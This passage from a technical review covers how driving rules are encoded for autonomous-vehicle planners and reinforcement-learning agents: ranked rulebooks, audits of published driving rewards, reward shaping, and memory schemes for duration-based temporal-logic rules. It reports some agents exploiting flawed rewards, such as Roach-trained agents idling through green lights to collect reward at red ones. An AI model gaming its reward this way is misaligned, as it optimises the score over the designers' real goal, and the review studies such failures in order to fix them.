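This problem would remain even with perfect measurements. Halder and colleagues compare two plans with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), listing the higher-ranked rule first. A strict ranking picks the first plan, accepting a violation fifty times larger on the lower rule to gain 0.001 on the higher one. Hardly anyone would accept 98 extra seconds in the wrong lane for a millimetre of following distance, and this is the strongest reason to keep some way of trading one rule against another.

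The obvious repair is to ignore small differences, but a simple tolerance can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose the planner ignores differences in the gap of less than a metre, and three plans look like this:

| Plan | Gap shortfall (metres) | Time out of lane (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

B beats A because their gaps count as equal and B spends less time out of lane. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their gaps differ by more than a metre, so each plan loses to another.

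Halder and colleagues avoid the cycle by sorting violations into fixed intervals. They suggest, for instance, that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as about the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Each plan then has a whole number for each rule, and comparing whole numbers can't produce a cycle. A tiny difference can still matter if it crosses the boundary between two intervals.

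The intervals also make a single score possible again. In the main example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the ranking is no collisions, then progress, then staying in lane. Collisions have two levels, progress has seven and lane keeping has four, counting zero in each case. Lane keeping fits into two binary digits and progress into three, so the planner can write the three levels side by side as one binary number. In ordinary arithmetic, the score is 32 times the collision level plus 4 times the progress level plus the lane level:

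| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets farthest and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is a weighted sum that meets the $B/e$ condition. The lane level can reach 3 and progress levels differ by at least 1, so the progress weight must be more than 3 times the lane weight, and it is 4 times. Without the intervals, the third plan would rank first because it gets slightly farther than the others, even though the car never returns to its lane.

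Halder and colleagues tested a one-dimensional system with eight ranked rules in 10,000 random scenarios and found that finer intervals brought the solutions closer to those of the exact ranking. But finer intervals also bring back the trivial gains, so a designer who wants to suppress them has to choose the interval widths by judging which differences matter.

A planner that only compares whole numbers can handle large scores, since software can store integers of any length. A learning agent has more difficulty, because neural networks commonly use numbers with about seven significant digits or fewer. Fifteen rules with three binary digits each produce scores of up to 14 decimal digits. If a critic estimated such a score directly, rounding would remove the digits that represent the lower-ranked rules.

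Ranking the rules also leaves trade-offs within each rule that need weights. Two of the plans above drift equally far out of the lane, so ordinary robustness gives them the same lane violation, even though only one returns. Halder and colleagues therefore measure size and duration together, with a weight that sets how much one counts relative to the other. A following-distance rule needs a similar weight to compare one second at 5 metres with ten seconds at 15 metres.

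Their planner is meant as a fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and another program may try to repair a trajectory that doesn't. Their planner looks for the least bad violation only if both fail. A human operator or an automated check should then approve the manoeuvre. If neither does, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

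Other planners in 2026 handled uncertainty about what other drivers will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), a co-author of the rulebook paper, compares trajectories by the range of reactions each would provoke from other road users, and proves that the resulting preferences never form a cycle, even when some rules are unranked. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) combines hard constraints with soft penalties, for situations such as another car either yielding or keeping going. This is in effect a two-level ranking, with the hard constraints first and the soft penalties traded off against each other below them. It is simpler than a full rulebook, but it needs a fallback when no plan can meet all the hard constraints.

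### Someone still has to choose the order

A wrong order can leave a car stuck. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a scenario in which the ego vehicle stops behind a parked vehicle, because stopping breaks only a low-priority rule while going around would break the lane-keeping rule above it. The paper calls this behaviour undesirable, although it is correct under the ranking. The ranking keeps the car there however long it has to wait, whereas numerical penalties would let a long wait outweigh leaving the lane. If the penalty were 10 points for leaving the lane and 1 point for each second of waiting, the agent would do better to go around any obstacle that would block it for more than ten seconds.

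The paper's remedy is to change the rulebook, for example by adding a rule about reaching the goal and ranking it above lane keeping. Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping from the start. This ranking keeps the car from staying parked, but the car may then leave its lane for any gain in progress large enough to reach the next interval.

Some choices about how to rank the rules are moral. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead and approaching slowly, one of them on the wrong side of the road in the ego vehicle's lane. At 9.5 m/s and with limited braking, the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions for which it was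 at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than in the first case, which protects the operator from liability but makes the crash harder.

Censi and colleagues want such questions settled by national or global regulations, developed after public debate, and not by engineers. The regulations would fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers would be free to fill in the rest. Human safety ranks at the top, and they consider almost everything below it open to discussion. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how, or how far, autonomous vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

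Rulebooks allow some of these decisions to be postponed. A regulator can leave two rules unranked, and a manufacturer can later rank them, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference already in the rulebook, but inserting a new rule higher up might. They estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, so most rules would share a group with others. Rules of equal rank can be merged with a weighted sum, and in their lane-change experiment the choice of weight changed the car's path.

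## Rewarding outcomes instead of rule-following

A rulebook, even one with 200 rules, measures how a car drives. Some researchers would rather measure the outcomes of the drive: whether the car arrives, harms nobody and stays within the law. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and note that standard textbooks contain similar advice.

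People mostly care about following distance because a short gap makes a collision more likely, so on this view a penalty for a short gap is usually a hint. Researchers call adding such hints to a reward "reward shaping". It is tempting in driving because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end.

The agent maximises the total reward, including the hints, so a hint can lead it away from the best action. If a truck ahead starts to shed its load, the safest response may be to pull into a short gap in the next lane, but a penalty on short gaps discourages that. A reward that counts both fuel and collisions also makes the agent trade one against the other, but both are real goals, so with the right weights the result is better driving overall.

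One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined includes a bonus that grows with the agent's distance from the nearest vehicle, up to 20 metres. On a one-minute drive with no other vehicle in range, this bonus totals 450 points, while arriving adds 100 and a collision subtracts 50. An agent that drove at half the speed could collect the bonus for twice as long.

### An audit of published rewards

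Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping and four did not, and found the other two arguable. The shaping encouraged behaviours such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, not changing lanes and keeping the turn signal off.

They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none stated which parts of the reward were hints and which were the real goal. Only two acknowledged the shaping. In one of these, about a racing game, the cars failed to take the best line through bends partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

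The next test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. The reward published with the CARLA simulator, for example, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0.

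The CARLA reward gives terrible driving a higher score than not driving at all. An agent trained on it still has an incentive to avoid crashing, because a completed drive scores about 1,003 and a crash loses half of those points.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so the question becomes how many crashes they accept in exchange for successful drives. Let $G$ be the total reward of a drive and $p$ the probability that a drive succeeds instead of ending in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

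$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful drive 10. If $p$ is the probability that a drive succeeds, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 10$p$ − 10(1 − $p$) = −5, which gives $p$ = 0.25. Driving therefore has the higher expected score as long as more than one drive succeeds for every three that crash. On a one-kilometre route where crashes happen halfway on average, the break-even point is one collision every 0.83 kilometres, made up of a third of a kilometre of successful driving and the half kilometre before the crash.

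They then applied the method to the two rewards. The reward for driving through crowds has an indifference point of about 25 successful 40-metre drives per crash, or roughly one kilometre per collision. The reward for crossing intersections has an indifference point of about five successful crossings per crash, or 110 metres per collision. Even at the stricter reward's indifference point, a car would crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

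The comparison is rough because one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, the estimate for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying their age group's crash rate by 37, and a 20-metre route through an intersection is more dangerous than an average 20 metres of road. But these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

A reward function needs a very large crash penalty to reflect a realistic risk tolerance. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) give an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. If a successful one-kilometre drive earns 10 points and staying parked earns nothing, a drive that ends in a crash would have to score about −8.3 million for driving and staying parked to have the same expected reward at that crash rate.

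An untrained agent given such a reward might correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that grows to its full size as the agent improves. The designer would set the final penalty in advance, based on how much risk people accept.

Designers usually choose a reward's weights and terms by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted them until the trained agent drove acceptably. The resulting reward may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and roads that the team used. This also biases comparisons between algorithms towards the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues don't object to tuning hints this way, provided the designer keeps them separate from the real goal.

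### What a later review recommends

The audit covers papers up to 2020. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults in a partly different set of papers. Nine had no reward term for passenger comfort. Two penalised hard braking, which could discourage an emergency stop. Progress terms could also make crashing earn more reward than waiting behind an obstacle.

For example, one reward from the earlier audit subtracts 1 point per second to encourage speed and 10 points for a collision, which also ends the episode. An agent that expects an obstacle to block its way for much more than ten seconds loses fewer points by driving into it.

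However, the 2024 review recommends more guidance, by combining the collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving. Abouelazm and colleagues also call for a framework to validate rewards.

The main argument for such guidance is that collisions give the agent too little feedback. Like a robustness score given only at the end of a drive, a collision penalty doesn't identify which decisions caused the result. As the agent improves, it crashes less often and gets even less feedback. With a following-distance penalty, it gets feedback as soon as it is dangerously close to the car ahead.

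### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

One kind of shaping provides this feedback without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole drive from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted sum of these amounts telescopes, because each state's potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next:

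$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every state that ends the drive, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the drive began. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from that starting point by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential is −5 when the gap is under 20 metres and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent loses 4.95 points when the gap becomes too short, gains 0.05 at each further step that it stays short, and gains 5 when it reopens. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, whether the gap was short for one second or thirty. The agent also regains the 5 points if it crashes, because the drive ends in a state with zero potential. The collision penalty therefore has to deter the agent from following too closely, and the shaping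 only helps it learn sooner that short gaps tend to precede collisions.

This kind of shaping works well if following distance matters only as a way to avoid crashes. But it can't make tailgating undesirable in itself. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors deliberately change the best policy by penalising tailgating alarms.

Keeping a safe distance is a legal duty, which is a good reason to include it in the reward. Knox and colleagues list obeying the law among the outcomes a driving reward should measure. One of their two arguable cases was a reward for keeping right when the lane is free. Only some American states require this, so they decided that whether the reward counted as shaping, a hint about how to drive, depended on where the car was driving. By the same reasoning, a penalty for breaking Germany's safe-distance rule measures an outcome, while a bonus for every extra metre of space is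 shaping.

It is still unclear how much the legal duty should count. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or even imprisonment, which are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60.

### A test of a risk penalty

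In their 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues tested the kind of guidance their review had recommended. They trained agents in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights. The agents used a camera and a laser scanner to choose a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and a conventional planner produced the trajectory.

The new part of the reward is a penalty for risk, which is largest when two vehicles are almost touching and fades to nearly zero beyond a desired clearance. Half of the penalty uses a fixed clearance of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other half uses RSS-based distances for vehicles travelling in the same or opposite directions. With the published parameters, a car following another at 3 m/s should leave about 3.5 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, this half uses time to collision instead. If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest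 one counts.

The comparison agent had the same reward without the risk penalty. It already received rewards or penalties for progress, traffic rules, driving style, comfort and collisions. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed:

| Traffic density | Risk penalty | Collided | Left the road | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
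| 0.5 | Yes | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | No | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | No | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21 per cent on average. This matches the average drop in percentage points, while the relative drop is about 40 per cent. The agents also succeeded more often at every density, so the guidance helped.

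But departures from the road rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, nearly half the size of the drop in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. That is odd, because their reward subtracts 50 points for leaving the road but only 37.5 for a collision at 3 m/s, roughly the agents' average speed. The most likely explanation is that the risk penalty pushed the agents away from other vehicles and sometimes off the road, the sort of distortion that critics of shaping expect. Leaving the road may still be better than hitting someone, but if so, the reward should penalize it less than a collision.

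The experiment has limited relevance to motorway driving because the agents never exceeded 6 m/s. Even the best agent collided in about a fifth of its drives in the lightest traffic.

### Simple rewards with much more training

Another answer to the shortage of feedback is to give the agent far more experience. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained an agent almost entirely on how much of its route it completed. The reward at each step is

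$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent obeys a soft constraint, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, so the agent loses the rest of the route. $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights.

The soft penalties are factors that multiply progress, so they can reduce a step's reward to zero but never below it. The agent therefore has no reason to end a drive early to escape them, as it might if they subtracted points. The whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the agent can't earn more by going in circles or driving slowly.

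Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with a popular, more detailed one from an earlier CARLA agent called Roach. The Roach reward is for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules compute. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so an agent can easily collect reward there by standing still, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time. Some agents learned to exploit this by staying stopped through the short green phase and waiting for the next red.

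The results are driving scores, which multiply route completion by penalties for infractions and have a maximum of 100. With 256 samples per training update, agents trained with the Roach reward scored 34 and those trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the simple-reward agents rose to 38 and the Roach agents fell to 2. The Roach agents had become stuck in a habit of not driving on many routes, which still earned them reward for position and direction. Larger updates make it practical to train on many computers at once, and the simple-reward agents reached 64 after 300 million samples.

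The detailed hints helped in small training runs but hurt performance in larger ones. An agent that followed hand-written rules still scored 73, although it knew in advance which dangerous situations were coming. The result is also weaker evidence against traffic rules than against hints, because the simple reward already penalises speeding. A designer could add a tailgating alarm as another soft factor, for example by halving the reward for progress while the alarm is on.

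Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained agents by self-play, meaning that the same policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation. Together, the agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres. The trained policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without being trained on any human driving. In the team's own simulator, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Americans drive fewer kilometres between reported crashes, but results from simulated traffic can't be fairly compared with those from real roads.

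They describe the reward as minimalistic. It covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. It includes lane centring, one of the hints from the 2021 audit, but not following distance. The weights on these terms varied at random between agents, and each agent could observe its own. A designer can therefore make one trained policy drive cautiously or aggressively by changing the weights it receives, without retraining it.

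The policy learned some manoeuvres that a strict lane rule would forbid. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to avoid a car that was accelerating towards it from behind.

Rewarding outcomes alone may not teach agents to keep an acceptable following distance. The most direct evidence comes from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), which used an even simpler reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. After 20 billion simulated steps, agents trained only by self-play reached their goals without a collision or leaving the road in about 97 per cent of tests among replayed human traffic. But they drove very fast, cut in on other cars, and followed more closely than agents that had also learned from human data. Cornelisse and colleagues partly blame discounting, which makes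 an earlier arrival worth more, whereas a human driver only wants to arrive on time. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that drivers trained purely to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people.

They added 30 minutes of recorded human driving instead of a distance rule. They first trained a network to imitate the recordings, then penalised the self-play agent for choosing actions very differently from that network. The share of tests in which the agent was at fault for a collision fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. The agents also kept longer following distances and stopped cutting in, though this finding comes from watching videos, not from measured gaps. The overall success rate hardly changed, because more agents left the road.

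A designer can have an agent imitate human drivers instead of writing down every convention of polite driving, but the agent may also pick up habits that the law forbids. More than a third of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' German recordings broke the safe-distance rule, so a designer can't rely on ordinary human driving to teach an agent to obey it.

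## How much the agent must remember for a rule about duration

A rule against tailgating requires no memory if it penalises every second the agent spends too close, because the reward then depends only on the present. But this also penalises the agent when other drivers cut in. A rule that lets the agent be too close for a short time is fairer, but the agent then needs some record of how long it has been too close.

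Researchers disagree about whether such a record is worth having and what form it should take. Proposals range from a single number to a copy of everything the agent observed during the time window. There is also some evidence that an agent can manage without a record. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two simulated tasks, one of them traffic control, in which the best policy requires memory but agents without memory still performed decently.

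### Two identical scenes

Take the event formula from the highway experiment, always$_{[0,10]}$ danger, with one reading per second and an invented penalty of 5 points. In two separate drives, the ego vehicle is 12 metres behind another car at 25 m/s, and the surrounding traffic is the same. The only difference is how long the ego vehicle has been that close:

| | 1 second of tailgating | 10 seconds of tailgating |
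|---|---|---|
| Close readings so far | 1 | 10 |
| Action | Idle | Idle |
| Next reading | Close | Close |
| Close readings in a row | 2 | 11 |
| Penalty | 0 | 5 |

The state, the action and the next state are identical, but the rewards differ, so no Markovian reward function can produce both. If one in five of these training scenes follows ten seconds of tailgating, Q-learning estimates an immediate penalty of about 1 point for both cars, which is too much for the one that has only just come close and too little for the one that has been tailgating.

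The average also shifts during training. When the agent starts to fall back sooner, it encounters fewer scenes that follow ten seconds of tailgating. The estimated penalty then drops, and staying close seems worthwhile again.

An agent may still drive well without keeping track of how long it has been too close. In the earlier example of a car cutting in 15 metres ahead, gentle braking widened the gap to 24 metres in three seconds. An agent that eases off whenever it is too close will never trigger a ten-second alarm.

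Memory helps when the agent benefits from staying close for a while, such as when it waits behind a truck for an opening in the left lane. An agent that knows how long it has been close can wait for nine seconds and then drop back. An agent that doesn't know can only compromise, for example by dropping back with a probability of 20 per cent at each close reading. It then stays close for five readings on average, but still reaches an eleventh consecutive close reading about 11 per cent of the time.

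### A counter is enough

For this formula, the agent needs only one extra number, $c$, which counts consecutive close readings:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(c_t + 1,\ 11) & \text{if danger holds in } s_{t+1},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The count starts at 1 if the first reading is close and at 0 if it isn't. The agent receives its ordinary reward at each step, minus 5 points whenever $c_{t+1} = 11$. A short proof shows that this reward is Markovian once the counter is part of the state:

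1. The update rule keeps $c_t$ equal to the number of consecutive close readings up to time $t$, capped at 11. So $c_t = 11$ exactly when the last eleven readings were all close, which is when always$_{[0,10]}$ danger holds for the window ending at $t$.
2. The new count depends only on $c_t$ and $s_{t+1}$. The reward therefore depends only on the current pair $(s_t, c_t)$, the action and the next pair.
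3. If the traffic's next state depends only on $s_t$ and the action, the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. Earlier history adds nothing.

The third step assumes that the agent needs no memory beyond the counter to predict the traffic. This may be false if another driver's intentions are hidden.

The designer can apply the penalty once per period of tailgating, instead of at every further close reading, by letting the counter run to 12 and subtracting points only when it reaches 11.

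The agent also has to observe the monitor's counter, or the two scenes will still look the same to it. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let the agent observe the state of the reward machine, and suggest adding the robustness of short formulas over a sliding window. But that robustness doesn't always show how long the gap has been too short. Suppose the threshold is 20 metres, and the gap shrinks from a steady 25 metres to a steady 15. The robustness is the smallest value of 20 minus the gap in an eleven-reading window. After one close reading, it is 20 − 25 = −5. After ten, it is still −5, because one reading of 25 metres remains in the window. Unless the reward machine counts the close readings, the agent can't tell how near it is to the penalty. Their highway agents improved during training anyway, which suggests that incomplete memory can be good enough.

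### Storing the recent history

A more general solution is to let the agent observe everything that the formula might depend on. Aksaray and colleagues replace the current state with the last $\tau$ states, where

$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\text{horizon}}{\Delta t} \right\rceil + 1$$

and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. The horizon is that of the formula inside the outermost "always" or "eventually". A ten-second window needs 11 states at one reading per second and 101 at ten readings per second. In the highway experiment, each observation consists of 20 numbers, the positions and speeds of five vehicles, so the agent would receive 220 or 2,020 numbers. The counter is a single number at either rate.

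When Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for every history, the number of estimates grows exponentially with the history length $\tau$, because $m$ states can form up to $m^\tau$ histories. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' experiments, a grid of 16 cells produced 676 three-step histories, even though the agent could only stay in place or move to a neighbouring cell.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already proposed storing history in this way, because an automaton that ignores elapsed time can't check a formula with time limits. But an automaton can track time by counting readings if they arrive at fixed intervals. Some rewards need even more history. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards the agent for how far events could shift in time without breaking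 the formula, so the agent has to store extra steps to cover the shift.

A stored history contains far more information than the tailgating rule needs. Even if the agent stored only whether each of the last eleven readings was close, there would be 2,048 possible patterns, but the agent needs to distinguish only twelve cases to apply the rule.

Some rules, however, require the agent to remember the pattern of past readings. If the ego vehicle may be close for at most five of the last ten readings, the agent has to know which readings were close, because the total changes as old readings drop out of the window. The cap on total time, which works well against deliberate tailgating, therefore requires more memory than a limit on each continuous period of close following.

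For other rules, no fixed window is long enough. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) points out that such a window always discards its oldest observation, whether or not it still matters. In one of its maze tasks, the agent needs to store only two observations, but the window would have to be unlimited because a poor policy can stay in the maze indefinitely. Similarly, a car in a work zone must stay below 25 miles per hour until it reaches the sign that ends the zone. In a traffic jam, the car may have passed the sign at the start an hour ago. However long the jam lasts, the agent only needs to remember a single yes-or-no flag, "in a work zone".

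### Flags for simple formulas

Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replace the stored history with one flag for each timed part of the formula. The flag for an "always" rises by a fixed amount at each reading that meets the condition and drops to zero at any other, so it is essentially the counter above, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The flag for an "eventually" jumps to 1 when the condition holds and then counts down. (The published update rule swaps "min" and "max". Taken literally, it would fill an "always" flag after a single reading.)

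They tested the flags on a robot in a grid of 36 cells that had to keep returning to two regions within a time limit. They trained it with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, using either flags or stored history:

| Stored states | Estimates to learn, flags | Estimates to learn, history | Minutes, flags | Minutes, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 17,000 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 1 million | 18 | 290 |
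| 6 | 11,700 | 8.1 million | 24 | Ran out of memory |

The flags cover only formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually" around timed parts that contain no further temporal operators. This excludes many formulas but few of the driving rules discussed so far. The formulas for "never too close for ten seconds" and "keep right unless overtaking" both have this form.

The safe-distance rule R_G1 refers to past events rather than future ones, but a countdown flag works for it too. The flag jumps to 1 when a car starts to cut in and reaches 0 when the three-second grace period ends. The agent needs a separate flag for each nearby vehicle, since several may cut in at different times.

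### Machines with clocks

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. A transition in a timed reward machine can require a clock to be above or below some value, and can reset it to zero. A machine that penalizes tailgating would reset its clock when the ego vehicle first comes too close, and apply the penalty if the vehicle is still too close when the clock reaches 10.

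The learner can treat all clock values above the largest number in the machine's conditions as one value, because they have the same effect. For the tailgating machine, this leaves twelve values, 0 to 10 and "more than 10", the same number as with the counter.

Roy and colleagues also let the agent choose how long to wait before each action. If it never waits, a clock that counts whole steps works just like the counter. Their environments stay still while the agent waits, but traffic keeps moving, so the waiting option doesn't transfer easily to driving.

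They also study clocks that measure time continuously, for which a best policy may not exist. An agent that benefits from staying close should leave as late as possible before the ten-second limit, but whatever moment it picks, a slightly later one would still be before the limit.

Adding clocks makes the state space much larger, although the agent may visit little of it. In Taxi, a small grid game with 500 states, one machine with clocks that count whole steps produced 51,000 combinations of game state, machine state and clock values. The agent visited 1,050 of them during training.

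An agent can also learn about several clock values from one real step, because the designer knows how the clock works and the learner can compute what the reward would have been at other values. Roy and colleagues call this counterfactual imagining, and it raised returns in both of their test environments, the grid games Taxi and Frozen Lake. It should suit tailgating well, because the ego vehicle's counter doesn't affect other cars. The agent could use a short following distance recorded at a count of 3 to learn about a count of 10 as well.

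### Networks that learn what to remember

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them. The most common kind in this work is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *Efficient Learning of Urban Driving Policies Using Bird's-Eye-View State Representations* (2023) uses an LSTM instead of a stack of past images, mainly because a single overhead image shows where other road users are but not how they are moving.

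An LSTM needs no formula, so it can also learn hidden information about other drivers. But it has to learn from the penalties alone that it should count close readings, that an adequate gap resets the count, and that the limit is eleven. A designer who has already written the rule knows all this and can provide the counter.

### An automaton built from the formula

In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues presented a method that constructs the memory automatically from any STL formula, however deeply nested. It works as follows:

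1. A translation procedure turns the formula into an automaton with a finite set of locations and one clock. Some locations are "accepting", meaning that the run is on track to satisfy the formula.
2. Where the formula requires two things at once, the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed. A copy that has to meet a new deadline starts with its clock at zero.
3. Where the formula allows alternatives, the agent chooses between them with an extra action.
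4. A memory list holds one entry per clock value, with the probability of being in each location. The agent observes this list together with the ordinary state.
5. The reward at each step is proportional to the total probability in accepting locations.

The probabilities come from splitting a parent's probability equally among its copies and from treating a reading near a threshold as only partly satisfying the test. In the worked example, a position just 0.1 inside the target region counts as inside with probability 0.6, so the agent is rewarded for leaving a margin.

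Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. In their experiments, however, they used the learning software's default discount factor instead of the discounting scheme from their theory.

The list can grow without limit, so the method caps it, at 50 entries in the experiments. Once the list is full, the method treats any new entry as a failure. This could cause trouble with a tailgating rule written as "whenever too close, eventually within ten seconds not too close", because every too-close reading starts a new deadline. At ten readings per second, the list would fill after about five seconds of tailgating, and the agent would start to lose reward even though the rule allows ten seconds.

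The counter avoids this by tracking only the oldest deadline, which is enough because one adequate reading meets all the deadlines. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge the limit and suggest storing ranges of clock values instead of separate entries.

### Five environments and a 30-step deadline

They tested the method on tasks that don't involve driving, using cart-pole, three robot arms (Reacher, Pusher and Fetch) and a robotic hand (Adroit). The formula concerned one horizontal position $x$, rescaled so that it would work for every system. The partial task was to move $x$ above 3 and later below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. The full task added a deadline: after each visit to either target region, $x$ had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps.

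The researchers compared two versions of their method, one with gradual thresholds and one with strict yes-or-no tests, against four baselines. Three baselines observed the current state and the last 5, 50 or 500 values of $x$, and the fourth used an LSTM with 256 units. The researchers trained every agent with PPO for 400,000 steps, in episodes of up to 500 steps, with five random seeds, and tested each agent on 100 episodes every 5,000 steps.

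On the partial task, both versions of the automaton method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent. They beat the baselines everywhere except Fetch, where the baselines were competitive. On the full task, the baselines did much worse, while both versions reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. The gradual thresholds made little difference to how often agents satisfied the formula, but usually led them to satisfy it by a wider margin.

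The baselines had enough information, since a stack of 50 values covers the 30-step deadline and a stack of 500 covers the whole episode. They failed because they didn't learn to use that information in 400,000 steps, which is only about 800 full episodes. The driving agent that earned a simple reward for route completion trained on 300 million samples, and the baselines might have caught up with that much experience.

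The baselines also had a different reward, the robustness of the formula computed as the episode unfolded, while the automaton agents received the automaton's own reward. The baselines were behind in four of the five environments even on the partial task, which needs little memory, so the difference in reward probably accounts for some of the gap.

Roy and colleagues' results show how much the reward can matter even when the clocks are the same. Their taxi had to wait at least 12 time units before picking up a passenger, then visit a green zone within 15 units and reach the destination within another 15. The agent failed to learn the task reliably when rewarded only at the end, but succeeded with intermediate rewards.

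Bozkurt and colleagues' results are good evidence for the combination of the automaton's memory and reward. They could have isolated the effect of memory by training the stacked and LSTM agents on the automaton's reward.

### A driving experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would train driving agents with the same reward, including a penalty at the eleventh consecutive close reading, and vary only what they remember. One group would have no memory, and the others would have the counter, the last eleven observations or an LSTM. Another group without memory would instead receive a penalty for every second spent too close, to test whether the duration rule is worth having.

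The test drives should include cut-ins, merges from a ramp and waits behind slow trucks, because staying close for a few seconds can be useful in those situations. The researchers would measure how often each agent tailgates for too long, how hard it brakes after a cut-in, how long its trips take and how often it crashes. They should also repeat the experiment at ten decisions per second, where the stored history grows to 101 observations, and with much longer training, in case that is all the LSTM needs.

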